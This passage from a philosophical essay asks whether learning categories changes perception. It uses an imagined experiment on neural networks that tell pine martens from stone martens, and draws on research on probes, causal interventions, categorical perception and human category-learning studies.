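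Layers still help show where two learners diverge. But training adjusts weights throughout the network, so the species learner and the size learner will differ a little almost everywhere. The experimenter needs to know whether a given difference has anything to do with telling martens apart.

### What a probe can read out

A probe seems to offer a cleaner test, in which a network perceives the difference between the species at a layer if a simple classifier can recover that difference from the layer. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) show that this leaves much unsettled. They review what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by a representation and find three broad conceptions. On the most permissive, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A second requires the information to be useful and in a format that some later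 process could use. A third requires that the system actually use it.

On the permissive conception, learning can never make a network's representation more informative than the photograph, because processing can lose information about the input but cannot add any. Species training could at most stop the network from losing some of it. Learning can, however, change the format of the information. Suppose two entries in a representation, *a* and *b*, are each either 1 or −1, and they have the same sign for every pine marten and opposite signs for every stone marten. Together they fully determine the species, but a linear probe, which can only draw one straight boundary, will get at most three of the four combinations right. If the next layer computes *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b* and replaces negative values with zero, the two results add up to 2 for every pine marten and 0 for every stone marten,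 so a linear probe on this layer can classify every case correctly.

If lessons in species produced that second layer, a linear probe suggests that they also made the difference perceivable. But a more powerful probe would have recovered the species from *a* and *b* even before the lessons. Baker and colleagues point out that, with a complicated enough decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects. Whether the lessons made the difference perceivable can therefore depend as arbitrarily on the choice of probe as on the choice of layer.

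Probes can also recover distinctions that the training labels ignore. Baker and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Patel and colleagues that, in networks trained only to categorise objects, a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the middle layers but not from the input or the output. If so, sorting by category makes some irrelevant differences easier to decode before the network discards them. A defender of the weak thesis would hope to find the same pattern for throat colour in the size learner.

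### From readable to used

A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this on vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide a picture into patches, and a mechanism called attention passes information between the patches and a separate summary entry. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but those patches had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the object patches did influence the answer, although the probe could read the count from them only weakly. A plausible explanation is that by the final layers attention no longer carries the count from the patches to the summary.

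*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates what a probe relies on from what the model relies on by splitting the model's representation into many features and removing some of them. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Removing features that mattered to both flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in the multimodal model Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full representation performed at ceiling at every layer, while intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

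Part of the trouble is that an unrestricted probe can exploit chance correlations. In any finite sample, even a direction in the representation that the network never uses will correlate slightly with the target. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes decoded their target along directions that failed when the experimenters intervened on them. This happened in a toy transformer even with exhaustive data, so collecting more photographs would not always help. Probes with a penalty on large weights came much closer to the directions found by an intervention-based search. The paper suggests setting the penalty's strength by how well intervention works rather than by how well the probe decodes.

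To find out whether a network uses a distinction, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the network's output changes. Let *u* be the direction that separates yellow throats from white ones at some layer. The experimenter runs a photograph of a stone marten up to that layer, replaces the representation *h* with *h* + *αu*, choosing *α* so that the throat registers as yellow, and then runs the remaining layers. If the species learner uses this information, its answer should change to "pine marten".

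The size learner will say "medium" before and after, and here the test is easy to misread. If the readout scores "medium" with weights *v*, the change in the score is

*v* · (*h* + *αu*) − *v* · *h* = *α*(*v* · *u*)

which is zero whenever the readout ignores throats. That is exactly the arrangement the weak thesis describes. The experimenter has to intervene while the learner is doing something that could depend on throat colour, such as picking the odd one out.

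Changing the picture is sometimes enough to show which features a system uses. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs attacked cardboard cut-outs that shared only the general shape and movement of worms, which suggests that frogs catch their prey using those features alone. An experimenter could similarly repaint a marten's throat in a picture. Baker and colleagues caution, however, that an unnatural stimulus might engage a different mechanism from the usual one.

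### What the system can do

Tests of ability fit the strong thesis best, because it is a claim about what a learner *can* perceive. In these tests, the learner has to match, discriminate or search without using the category names in dispute. A plain classifier can't pick the odd one out of three photographs, so the experimenter must add a rule. The simplest is to choose the photograph whose representation lies farthest from the other two. Unlike a probe, this rule isn't trained on species labels. But it gives every entry of the representation the same weight, so a difference between the backgrounds may outweigh a difference between the animals' throats.

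Even with people, success at such a task might come from judgement. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) collects markers that an effect belongs to perception. One is *adaptation*, in which a neutral area briefly looks bluish after someone stares at a yellow area. Another is *pop-out*, in which a red dot among dissimilar dots is obvious at once, however many dots there are.

Adaptation experiments bear on Fodor's and Churchland's claims about words. Arthur Samuel played people a series of words containing the sound /d/ and found that they then heard ambiguous sounds as /b/ more often. This happened even when noise had replaced the /d/, so that listeners only seemed to hear it. But a real word, "gift", caused no more adaptation than the non-word "giss". Block concludes that people perceive speech sounds and that spoken words belong to cognition. This is a problem for Fodor,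 who had counted grammatical properties such as being a noun as observable. But Hanif and colleagues found a robust adaptation effect for written words. That gives some support to Churchland's claim that readers come to perceive words by eye, though Block notes that another experiment with printed words found no such effect.

Search offers a way to test acquired categories. In people, the time needed to find a target among *m* other items is roughly

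*T* = *T*₀ + *cm*

where *c* is the cost of each extra item. The cost is close to zero when the target pops out, and it rises as the other items come to look more like the target. In experiments by Bria Long and colleagues, people found a picture of an animal faster among artefacts than among other animals. When they searched for food, it made no difference whether the other items were food. Block takes this to suggest that people perceive animacy but not the property of being food. If he is right, the result counts against the claim that acquiring a category makes the kind perceivable, at least if perceiving a kind should make it easier to find. Few categories are more familiar than food.

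One could run the same test with a stone marten hidden among pine martens. A feedforward network takes the same number of steps for every picture, so the experimenter would have to measure errors instead of time. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) gave visual search tasks to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Advanced models showed human-like pop-out when the target differed in colour or size, but their performance was limited when they had to search for a combination of features. The experimenters chose these simple features, so the results are only weak evidence about learned kinds, but they show that visual search can be used to test machines.

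Block admits that his method is circular, since what counts as visual similarity in a search task, for example, depends on other techniques for identifying what is visual. He calls the circularity benign because independent markers tend to classify cases the same way. The markers are less useful for networks, because a classifier with frozen weights gives a photograph the same representation whatever came before it and so cannot adapt. Block allows that a robot might perceive slowly and without adaptation or pop-out. The markers are good evidence of perception when a system shows them, but a network that lacks them may still discriminate martens well.

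Block also warns against inferring too much from recognition, writing that he can visually recognise a pipe wrench without seeing it *as* a pipe wrench. A correct label may come from a judgement based on shape and colour, so the species learner's answers cannot show that it perceives the kind. Discrimination is a better test, and intervening on the network can then show which layers the ability to discriminate depends on. Using both methods makes it unnecessary to decide in advance where perception ends and judgement begins.

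### Training without beliefs

A plain feedforward classifier can show diachronic penetration but not synchronic penetration. Its answer is a function *F*(*x*; *W*) of the photograph and the weights. Training changes *W*, but once training stops, *W* is fixed and the photograph is the only thing that varies. Synchronic penetration needs a further ingredient, a belief *B* that can change while *x* and *W* stay the same:

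*F*(*x*, *B*; *W*)

The classifier has no such store, so nobody can tell it that the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are equal and then check whether they still look unequal to it. Its failure to show synchronic penetration is therefore not evidence for Fodor's theory of encapsulation.

People do have such a store, and in at least one case it seems to influence hearing. Leonard and colleagues (2016) recorded directly from the surface of patients' brains while the patients listened to a word that noise had made ambiguous between "faster" and "factor". A sentence about driving on the highway could make them hear "faster". When it did, the auditory cortex produced the pattern for the missing /s/ at about the same time as it would have for a real one, after activity in a frontal area that processes context. Block accepts this as cognition penetrating perception. He still thinks there is a border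 between the two, because on his view it depends on the kind of representation on each side and not on encapsulation.

Multimodal models come closer to having a *B*, because the text that accompanies a picture can change while the picture stays the same. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) applies this idea to familiar illusions. A different answer under a different instruction would not be enough to show a change in perception, since the instruction may affect only the report. If a model is built to finish encoding the picture before combining it with the text, the text cannot influence the encoding, so that stage is encapsulated by design.

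### People and other learners

The marten experiment would be of limited interest to psychologists if networks process pictures quite differently from people. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, argue that current deep neural networks (DNNs) are poor models of human vision. Many claims that networks and people see similarly rest on using a network's representations to predict brain activity or behaviour for large sets of natural photographs. Shape and texture tend to go together in such photographs, so a network that responds to texture may predict the activity of a brain that responds to shape. Controlled experiments that separate the two usually reveal differences between networks and people. Baker and Elder (2022), for instance, found that people rely heavily on how the parts of an object fit together and that networks do not.

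De Vries and colleagues (2022) reported that a network acquires categorical perception of colour by learning to classify objects. But Bowers and colleagues point out that an untrained network in the same study also showed some of the effect. The marten experiment therefore needs an untrained copy of the network for comparison. Otherwise, the experimenter may attribute to the labels an effect that was present before training.

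An intervention can establish that a network uses some information without establishing that people use it too. Sexton and Love (2022) replaced the representation in one layer of a network with a transformed recording of a human brain's response to the same picture. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, so they inferred that the two representations were similar. But accuracy had fallen from about 80 per cent to under 10 in one experiment, and from about 58 per cent to under 2 in another. Bowers and colleagues argue that even the above-chance accuracy proves little, since the transformation might have turned signals about shape into signals about texture.

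Other researchers have defended networks. Golan and colleagues argue that these models offer unprecedented mechanistic explanations of how people make sense of complex natural images, and that one network's failure does not refute networks in general. DiCarlo and colleagues complain that the critics offer nothing better, and Wichmann and colleagues see no evidence that future designs must share the present faults. Bowers and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning networks. They also argue that older models, some of which can process only line drawings, explain more of what psychologists have found. They acknowledge some successes, such as the work of Storrs and colleagues (2021), who reproduced human illusions of gloss with networks trained without labels, but not with networks trained on labels.

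Bowers and colleagues have the stronger argument about people. The replies mostly defend networks as a long-term research programme, but the programme's promise doesn't justify assuming that a current classifier learns martens as a birdwatcher or a child would. The gloss result gives particular reason for caution here, because both marten learners train on labels.

The strong thesis, however, is about learners in general. If the size learner can tell the martens apart without being taught species, the thesis is false of at least one learner, so it cannot be a law about all of them. If the size learner cannot tell them apart, and teaching it species makes it able to, the thesis is true of at least one learner in at least one case. Both conclusions require the network to perceive only in the sense of discriminating, whether or not it resembles a person.

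Networks have an advantage here because the experimenter controls all their training data. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, compares this to controlled rearing, in which researchers raise animals in surroundings they have designed. He also warns that performance on a single task is weak evidence of the underlying ability. The language model GPT-3 did well on a classic test of reasoning about false beliefs, then failed when another researcher made small changes to the task. Failure on one task can also mislead, so we should conclude that the size learner cannot tell the martens apart only if it fails at matching, search and odd-one-out.

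Churchland's later work was largely about such networks. In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Matthew J. Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, argues that philosophers of AI have neglected it. From about 1986 Churchland described the space of a trained network's representations as a map. A network that has learned to classify faces as male or female, for example, has a region for each, with ambiguous faces near the boundary. In his account, concepts are dense regions of the map, and thinking consists of transforming one set of activation values into another. Churchland meant this as an account of the brain, but Brown points out that it applies to artificial networks whether or not they are good models of brains. Brown also thinks the technical advances since Churchland's main work make little philosophical difference.

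The map describes well what the two marten learners have acquired, but it does not settle whether they perceive differently. Churchland's account treats every step from photograph to label as the same kind of transformation, so it gives no reason to end perception at one layer rather than another. A separate region for each species also does not show that the network uses the separation.

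## How learning categories stretches and shrinks perceived differences

English speakers tell "ba" from "da" more easily than they tell apart two versions of "ba" that differ just as much physically. Liberman and colleagues showed this in 1957 with synthetic syllables that changed in equal steps from one sound to the other. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, trace a long line of research back to that experiment. The effect is called *categorical perception*, which means that items on opposite sides of a category boundary are easier to tell apart than equally different items within a category. Later experimenters found it with musical intervals and with faces that morph gradually from Kennedy's into Clinton's, and they also found categorical perception in other animals. In speech, the boundaries depend on the listener's language, so learning must help determine where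 they fall.

Categorical perception is an effect on discrimination, so it bears directly on the dispute about the martens, but it is not automatically evidence that learning a category changes perception. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) distinguishes an acquired account, on which learning the category warps the representation, from a structural account, on which the format of the representation produces the warping whether or not the system has learned the category. The paper examines how language models represent numbers around the points where the digit count changes. The step from 99 to 100 adds a digit and the step from 98 to 99 does not, so a model might treat the two steps differently without having learned that three-digit numbers form a category.

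Colour is a similar case in people. According to *Language writ large*, the bands people see in a rainbow have little to do with learning to name the main colours, and learning other categories produces much weaker and subtler effects. Comparing learners before and after training can show whether learning produced an effect or whether it was already there.

### Why training on labels stretches a representation

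Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) argue in *Category learning in deep neural networks* that any classifier that learns its labels well enough will show categorical perception as a by-product. They first worked out the theory for brains, and the 2025 paper extends it to artificial networks with many layers.

To follow the argument, suppose that the throats of martens vary continuously from white to yellow. On a scale *x*, stone martens average −1 and pine martens +1. Throat colour follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 in each species, and the species are equally common. (This makes the imaginary martens much harder to classify than real ones.) The probability that an animal with throat colour *x* is a pine marten is then

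*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*))

which is 50 per cent at *x* = 0, the category boundary, and 98 per cent at *x* = 2.

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For each photograph, the usual loss is −ln *g*, where *g* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's equations split the average loss into three parts:

average loss = *H*(*Y*|*S*) + [*I*(*Y*;*S*) − *I*(*Y*;*R*)] + *D*

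Here *S* is the photograph, *R* is the representation just before the readout and *Y* is the category, in this case the species. *H*(*Y*|*S*) is the ambiguity of the photographs themselves, which training cannot remove. *I*(*Y*;*S*) is the mutual information between species and photograph, or how much the photograph reduces uncertainty about the species, and *I*(*Y*;*R*) is the same quantity for the representation. The difference in brackets is the information about the species that the layers have lost. *D* measures how far the readout's probabilities are from the best possible given *R*.

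According to the weak thesis, training lowers only *D*. That could be true of a network whose representation already carried all the information the photograph contains about the species. In any other network, improving the readout alone cannot minimize the loss. Training must also make the representation carry as much information about the category as possible.

The next step is to find out what such a representation looks like. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume that the layer has many units and that their activations vary slightly at random. Under these conditions,

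*I*(*Y*;*R*) ≈ *I*(*Y*;*X*) − ½ ∫ [*F*cat(*x*)/*F*code(*x*)] *P*(*x*) d*x*

where *I*(*Y*;*X*) is the information that throat colour carries about the species and *P*(*x*) describes how common each throat colour is. *F*code is the *neural Fisher information*. It measures how much the representation changes, relative to its noise, when the throat becomes slightly yellower. *F*cat is the *categorical Fisher information*, which measures how quickly the probabilities of the two species change. The representation loses most where *F*cat is large and *F*code is small. A network that has limited sensitivity should therefore concentrate it where a small change in colour says most about the species.

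At the boundary, noise that makes a throat register as 0.5 units yellower than it is raises the apparent probability of a pine marten from 50 to 73 per cent. The same error at *x* = 1.5 raises it only from 95 to 98 per cent, which hardly ever changes the answer.

For two categories, the categorical Fisher information is

*F*cat(*x*) = (d*p*/d*x*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)]

and for these martens it simplifies to 4*p*(1 − *p*). It is 1 at the boundary and about 0.07 at *x* = 2. To turn this into a prediction about discrimination, take two throats that differ by a small amount *δ*. An ideal observer of the representation can separate them by

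*d*′ = *δ*√*F*code(*x*)

standard deviations. If *F*code is proportional to *F*cat, discriminability at *x* = 2 is √0.07 of its peak, or roughly a quarter.

That figure depends on what limits the network's sensitivity. The formula for *I*(*Y*;*R*) allows *F*code to grow everywhere at once, so the theory needs a further constraint. If the constraint limits how much information the representation can carry about throat colour, the best *F*code is proportional to *F*cat. If it limits the average value of *F*code, the best *F*code is proportional to the square root of *F*cat and so falls off more gently.

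| Throat colour *x* | Probability of pine marten | *F*cat | *d*′ as a share of its peak, information limited | *d*′ as a share of its peak, average *F*code limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (average pine marten) | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Suppose two throats at the boundary differ enough that the ideal observer can tell which is yellower 84 per cent of the time. For a pair around *x* = 2 that differs by the same amount, it would be right about 60 per cent of the time under the first constraint and 70 per cent under the second. Only about one pine marten in six has a throat yellower than *x* = 2, so the loss of discriminability is milder for most of the species.

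The strong thesis would require *d*′ to be zero inside the category, but in this example it never is, because *p* never reaches 1. The theory does not guarantee good discrimination, though, since *d*′ keeps shrinking as *x* grows. The theory also describes an ideal learner with unlimited data and overlapping categories, so it would not cover species whose throats never overlapped.

Sensitivity peaks exactly at the boundary when the two species are equally variable. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that otherwise the peak shifts towards the more variable category. This happens because *F*cat depends on both how uncertain the category is and how fast the log odds of the two species change with *x*. The uncertainty is greatest at the boundary, but the log odds change faster further into the more variable category.

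The shift is usually small. With standard deviations of 0.6 for stone martens and 0.9 for pine martens, their formulas put the boundary at −0.09 and the peak at 0.01. But with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak at 0.81, not far below the average pine marten. Finding the best discrimination a little to one side of the boundary is therefore no reason to conclude that something other than the labels is responsible.

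### What happens in trained networks

Experimenters had seen this pattern in networks for years before the 2025 paper explained it. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, designed a simulation that separates the effect of labels from that of exposure. Their inputs were lists of *N* numbers, each 1 or −1, with *N* from 10 to 100. In every list, *k* of the numbers depended on which of two categories the list belonged to, and the rest were random.

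The network first learned, without any labels, to reconstruct lists from damaged copies. It then learned the categories until it classified 99 per cent of the lists correctly. Thériault and colleagues ran the simulation five times, with 1,500 lists each time, and compared the distances between representations after the first stage with those after the second.

Learning the labels generally moved members of different categories further apart and members of the same category closer together. How far it moved them depended on *k*. When most of the numbers in a list depended on the category, learning to reconstruct the lists had already separated the categories, and the labels changed little. As *k* fell, the labels mattered more. (At the very lowest values the separation weakened again, because all the distances had shrunk.)

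The decomposition of the loss explains why. If exposure leaves a representation that already carries nearly all the information about the category, training can do the rest by changing the readout, and the weak thesis is nearly true of that network. When the relevant features are few among many irrelevant ones, the representation has to change. Whether categories affect perception may therefore depend on how obvious the category already was. Cats and cars, an example from Thériault and colleagues, differ so much that a learner only needs to be told their names. Pine martens and stone martens differ in one patch of fur, so they are a better test of whether categories affect perception.

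The 2021 experiments by Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal resemble the original speech experiments more closely. To make images that changed gradually from one handwritten digit into another, they trained a separate network to compress each digit into a short description and rebuild the digit from it. They then moved in steps from the description of a 4 to that of a 9, and the network produced a plausible digit at each step. Averaging the pixels of the two images would only have laid one digit over the other.

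They then examined a classifier with two hidden layers (the layers between input and readout) of 256 units each. Before training, neighbouring images along the series were all about equally far apart in its representations. After it learned to classify digits, the distances peaked clearly where its output changed from 4 to 9. This comparison is evidence against a structural explanation, since the same images went into the same architecture both times.

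The result from one series might be due to chance, so they generated 4,500 others by pairing 100 examples of each digit with examples of every other digit. They kept the 1,650 in which the classifier never gave much probability to a third digit and the boundary was not too close to either end. In a network with three hidden layers, every hidden layer showed the effect on average, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers.

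Distance between representations is an imperfect measure of discriminability because it doesn't account for noise. To address this in their 2025 paper, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a new 4-to-9 series of 31 images, added noise to the last hidden layer, and calculated that layer's Fisher information exactly, averaging over ten training runs. Sensitivity again peaked near the boundary, and the distance measure from 2021 matched it almost perfectly apart from an overall scale. But they chose the noise themselves, and the match might be worse if the noise were correlated across units.

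Results with photographs were more varied. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a deeper network to tell cats from dogs with about 95 per cent accuracy, then tested it on a circular series of images that went from a dog to a cat, to a second cat, to a second dog and back to the first dog. Two of the four stretches crossed the category boundary, and the two that stayed within a category served as controls.

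In the early layers, the distances between images did not peak at the boundary between cats and dogs. They followed visible changes in the picture, and in one series the largest distance came where a tongue stuck out of the animal's mouth. In later layers the distances did peak at the boundary, but some images of the same animal were still far apart. In the last hidden layer, only images on opposite sides of the boundary were noticeably far apart. A larger network trained on a thousand kinds of object also became more categorical with depth, while an untrained copy showed no categorical effect at any layer.

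In the cat-and-dog network, the last hidden layer seems to support the strong thesis, while the first layers seem to support the weak one. If a task can use the intermediate layers, the network as a whole retains differences that its last layer has nearly discarded.

### Teaching people new categories

Experiments on networks can show what label training does to a representation, but not whether anything similar happens in people. Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019), in *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, taught volunteers to sort unfamiliar black-and-white textures into "Kalamites" and "Lakamites". Each texture was made of tiny squares scattered at random. At the easiest level, all six kinds of square depended on the category, and at the hardest only three did. The experimenters designed the textures so that no single spot would reveal the category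 and the difference would be hard to put into words.

Training consisted of 400 trials over about 45 minutes. In each trial, the volunteer pressed K or L and found out whether the answer was right. Volunteers counted as learners if they reached 80 per cent correct and stayed there. Learners made up 28 of the 42 people in the first experiment and 24 of the 41 in the second.

In the second experiment, volunteers also rated how different the textures looked, scoring the same 40 pairs before and after training from 1 (very similar) to 9 (very different). Learners' ratings rose by an average of 1.8 points for pairs from different categories and fell by 0.43 for pairs from the same category. The overall fall could easily be chance, although it was larger and statistically significant at the easier of the two levels. Among those who failed to learn, both kinds of rating rose slightly, but neither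 change was significant.

The experimenters also recorded electrical activity from the scalp during training. In learners, but not in the others, an early negative wave called the N1 became weaker and a later positive wave became stronger. The N1 occurs over the back of the head 150 to 220 milliseconds after a picture appears, and researchers usually associate it with perceptual processing. They associate the later wave with memory and decisions. Learners with a weaker N1 after training tended to show a larger increase in rated difference between the categories (a correlation of 0.60). The later wave had no such relation to the ratings.

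#### What the controls rule out

Because everyone received the same number of trials with feedback, exposure alone cannot explain why only the learners changed. This partly meets Fodor's demand for a cause other than hours of looking or listening.

Comparing learners with non-learners does not fully establish that learning caused the differences in perception, because the experimenters could not assign who would learn. In the second experiment, the eventual learners already differed from the rest before training began. They rated pairs from different categories about one point more different than pairs from the same category, while the gap for the others was only 0.3. Their N1 also differed before they reached the 80 per cent mark. A few volunteers scored above 80 per cent from the start.

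Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues suggest that these people had picked up the relevant features while rating the first 40 pairs. This is plausible and resembles the exposure stage in the simulations by Thériault and colleagues. But the learners may also have already been better at telling those textures apart. Even the changes during training could have led to successful sorting rather than resulted from it, if some people happened to notice the relevant features and could sort the textures for that reason. A stronger experiment would assign some volunteers at random to receive meaningless feedback on the same textures.

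Another problem is that similarity ratings can change when perception does not. *Category bias in similarity ratings*, which concerns judgements of faces, distinguishes perceptual biases from strategic ones. A volunteer may call two textures "very different" because she knows that one is a Kalamite and the other a Lakamite, even though they look just as they did before. In that case the categories have changed only her report, here a rating, as the weak thesis holds.

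Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues answer that volunteers pressed keys during training and did not say the names. This answer is weak, because the keys stood for the names. Their brain recordings are better evidence, since the ratings correlated with the early wave, the N1, and not with the later one. However, the N1 also varies with attention, which Fodor called a wild card. The learners may have come to attend to different features, and philosophers could still disagree about whether that counts as a change in perception.

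An experiment by Folstein and colleagues, which Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues describe, avoids several of these difficulties. Volunteers learned to classify pictures of cars, and the feature that mattered to the category varied from one volunteer to another. Then, in a brain scanner, they saw two cars in succession and reported only whether both had appeared in the same place. Activity in visual areas of the brain still changed when the cars differed in the feature that had mattered during training. Because that feature varied between volunteers, the result is hard to explain by some features being naturally easier to notice, and the task gave volunteers no reason to think about the categories. The experiment comes closer than the texture experiments to meeting Fodor's third condition, that rival systems should have rival effects, but it shows a difference in brain responses, not in what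 the volunteers could tell apart.

*Discrimination sensitivity of visual shapes sharpens in autistic adults* measured how well people could tell pairs of shapes apart (*d*′) before and after they learned to categorise them. Discrimination improved overall after training, and volunteers were slightly better at telling two shapes apart when they were on opposite sides of the category boundary. Non-autistic volunteers had this advantage before they were explicitly taught the categories, which the paper attributes to implicit learning. Autistic volunteers developed it only after training. So explicit training can sharpen discrimination at a boundary, but the advantage can also arise without it.

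More realistic pictures have produced similar changes, at least in perceived similarity. Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, report such a change in people who learned to classify skin lesions. Medical images like these are closer to the marten example than artificial textures are, because the experimenter doesn't choose which features go with the category.

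Together, the experiments with people make it likely that learning a category changes more than the answers people give, though none of them rules out every alternative explanation. They also show that the change can happen in forty-five minutes rather than years, a timescale between synchronic and diachronic penetration as McCauley and Henrich define them.

### How much difference survives inside a category

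The first researchers to study categorical perception believed something much closer to the strong thesis. On their model, listeners could discriminate speech sounds only by means of the labels they gave them. Suppose that a listener hears two sounds and then a third that repeats one of them, and has to say which. If the listener remembers only the labels, and guesses when the first two labels agree, the probability of a correct answer is

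½ + ½(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of labelling each sound "ba". A listener who labels one sound "ba" every time and the other nine times in ten would be right 50.5 per cent of the time, which is practically guessing. With 100 and 0 per cent, the listener would never make a mistake.

According to Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, listeners in these experiments, including the earliest, discriminated between sounds better than this model predicted from their labels. They heard differences between sounds that they gave the same label. If labels do not limit discrimination even for speech, whose categories people have practised all their lives, it would be surprising if they did so after an afternoon of learning to categorise Kalamites.

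The network results suggest why the model failed. The model places the whole effect at the readout, where two sounds with the same label become identical. In a trained network, the warping begins in earlier layers, which bring members of a category closer together without merging them. A listener who can use such a layer will discriminate best at the category boundary and better than chance elsewhere, without using labels.

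It is less clear that learning makes people *worse* than before at telling apart members of the same category. The texture experiments found a clear increase in perceived differences between categories but only an inconsistent decrease within them. The theory predicts how a trained network should distribute its sensitivity, but not whether its total sensitivity will rise or fall. A learner could therefore discriminate relatively poorly within a category simply because it had improved more at the boundary.

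Either outcome fits the intermediate thesis. Along a dimension that the labels divide, learning makes some differences easier to perceive than others, but the learner keeps some sensitivity to differences inside a category. The species learner should find two yellowish throats harder to tell apart than an equally different pair that straddles the boundary, but it should succeed with both given a good enough photograph or enough attempts. The theory predicts no sensitivity to differences that the labels ignore, such as throat colour for the size learner, because the categorical Fisher information is zero everywhere along that dimension.

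## What is lost when training ignores a distinction

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory predicts that a network has no sensitivity to differences its labels ignore, but it assumes that sensitivity is limited and must be concentrated where it helps to tell the labels apart. If networks did lack this sensitivity, the strong thesis would be right that a learner without a category cannot perceive the kind. But a network with sensitivity to spare could register throat colour and still judge size perfectly.

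### Two bits of breed and one bit of label

Suppose a trainer shows a network photographs of four equally common breeds (Dalmatians, poodles, Siamese cats and Persian cats) but labels them only "dog" or "cat". Specifying the breed takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits and specifying the label takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so each label leaves out one bit of information about the breed.

Two networks could learn this task perfectly. In one, the last representation is a single number *s*, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The other also has a number *t*, which is 1 for Dalmatians and Siamese and −1 for poodles and Persians, but its readout doesn't use *t*. Both networks assign the correct label a probability of 1, so both have a training loss of zero. Yet a probe for breed would be right every time on the network with *t* and only half the time on the network without it.

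Labels for the four breeds would separate the two networks. If *g* is the probability that a network gives to the correct answer, the loss on a breed label is

−log₂ *g*(breed) = −log₂ *g*(dog or cat) − log₂ *g*(breed, given dog or cat)

Training on "dog" and "cat" lowers only the term for dog or cat. The remaining term averages at least 1 bit in the network without *t* but can fall to zero in the network with *t*. A network trained on the coarse categories can therefore lose the distinction between breeds, but it doesn't have to.

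If a layer does discard the breed, no later layer can recover it from that layer's output. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes the layers as a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before. Writing *B* for the breed,

*I*(*B*;*h*₁) ≥ *I*(*B*;*h*₂) ≥ … ≥ *I*(*B*;*h*ₙ)

The reasoning is the same as for Churchland's fixed sensations. Many modern networks have connections that skip layers. In these networks, the rule applies only where all the routes have rejoined.

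If a layer gives exactly the same values for both breeds, a longer look will not help, as the strong thesis also implies. But it can help if the values differ even slightly, including when noise mostly hides the difference. Averaging over *n* photographs of the same animal, with independent noise in each, increases the separation between the breeds, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of √*n*. In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.01 on the throat patch, 10,000 photographs of the animal would raise accuracy from 50.4 to 84 per cent.

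Even a layer that has completely lost a distinction may regain it, because the photograph still contains the distinction and further training can change the weights that discarded it.

### The same pictures under coarser labels

In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (2021), Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan trained identical convolutional networks on photographs of 30 kinds of object, such as dogs, bananas and vans. One network learned the names of the 30 kinds, while another learned only ten broader groups, such as mammals, fruit and vehicles. Ahn and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each network to name the 30 kinds and tested the probes on photographs from a different collection.

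The probe was right 87 per cent of the time on the network that had learned the names, and 80 per cent of the time on the network that had learned only the groups. If the second network had kept only the group, the best possible probe could only have given the same answer for every kind in a group. It would have been right about ten of the thirty kinds, or about 33 per cent of the time if the kinds were equally common. So the second network had kept a great deal of information that its labels left out.

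But the distinctions had become less prominent. Ahn and colleagues also classified each photograph by finding the kind whose average representation it most resembled. Unlike a probe, this rule cannot give extra weight to the most useful entries in the representation. Accuracy was 80 per cent after training on names and 66 per cent after training on groups, a gap twice as wide as with the probe. This fits the intermediate thesis, but it is not a hard test of the strong thesis, because a banana differs from other fruit far more than a pine marten differs from a stone marten.

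Dog breeds are a harder case. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared a network trained on 1,000 specific labels, including many breeds, with one trained on 308 everyday labels such as "dog". Dogs were scattered over several clusters in the first network but formed one tight cluster in the second. When given a single Dalmatian with a new name, the second network was also more likely to extend the name to other breeds. Its representations explained 57 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of how similar pictures were, against 38 per cent for the first network. The labels may not account for all of these differences, because Peterson and colleagues trained the second network themselves but used a ready-made one for the specific labels. The tight cluster means that the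 breeds' representations had become more alike, but a probe might still separate them.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks with as few as two classes. To create the classes, they took an existing network's representations of about a million photographs and split them at the median along the direction in which they varied most. Splitting again along the next direction made four classes, and so on up to 64. They then trained hundreds of new networks from scratch, varying only the classes among networks of the same design.

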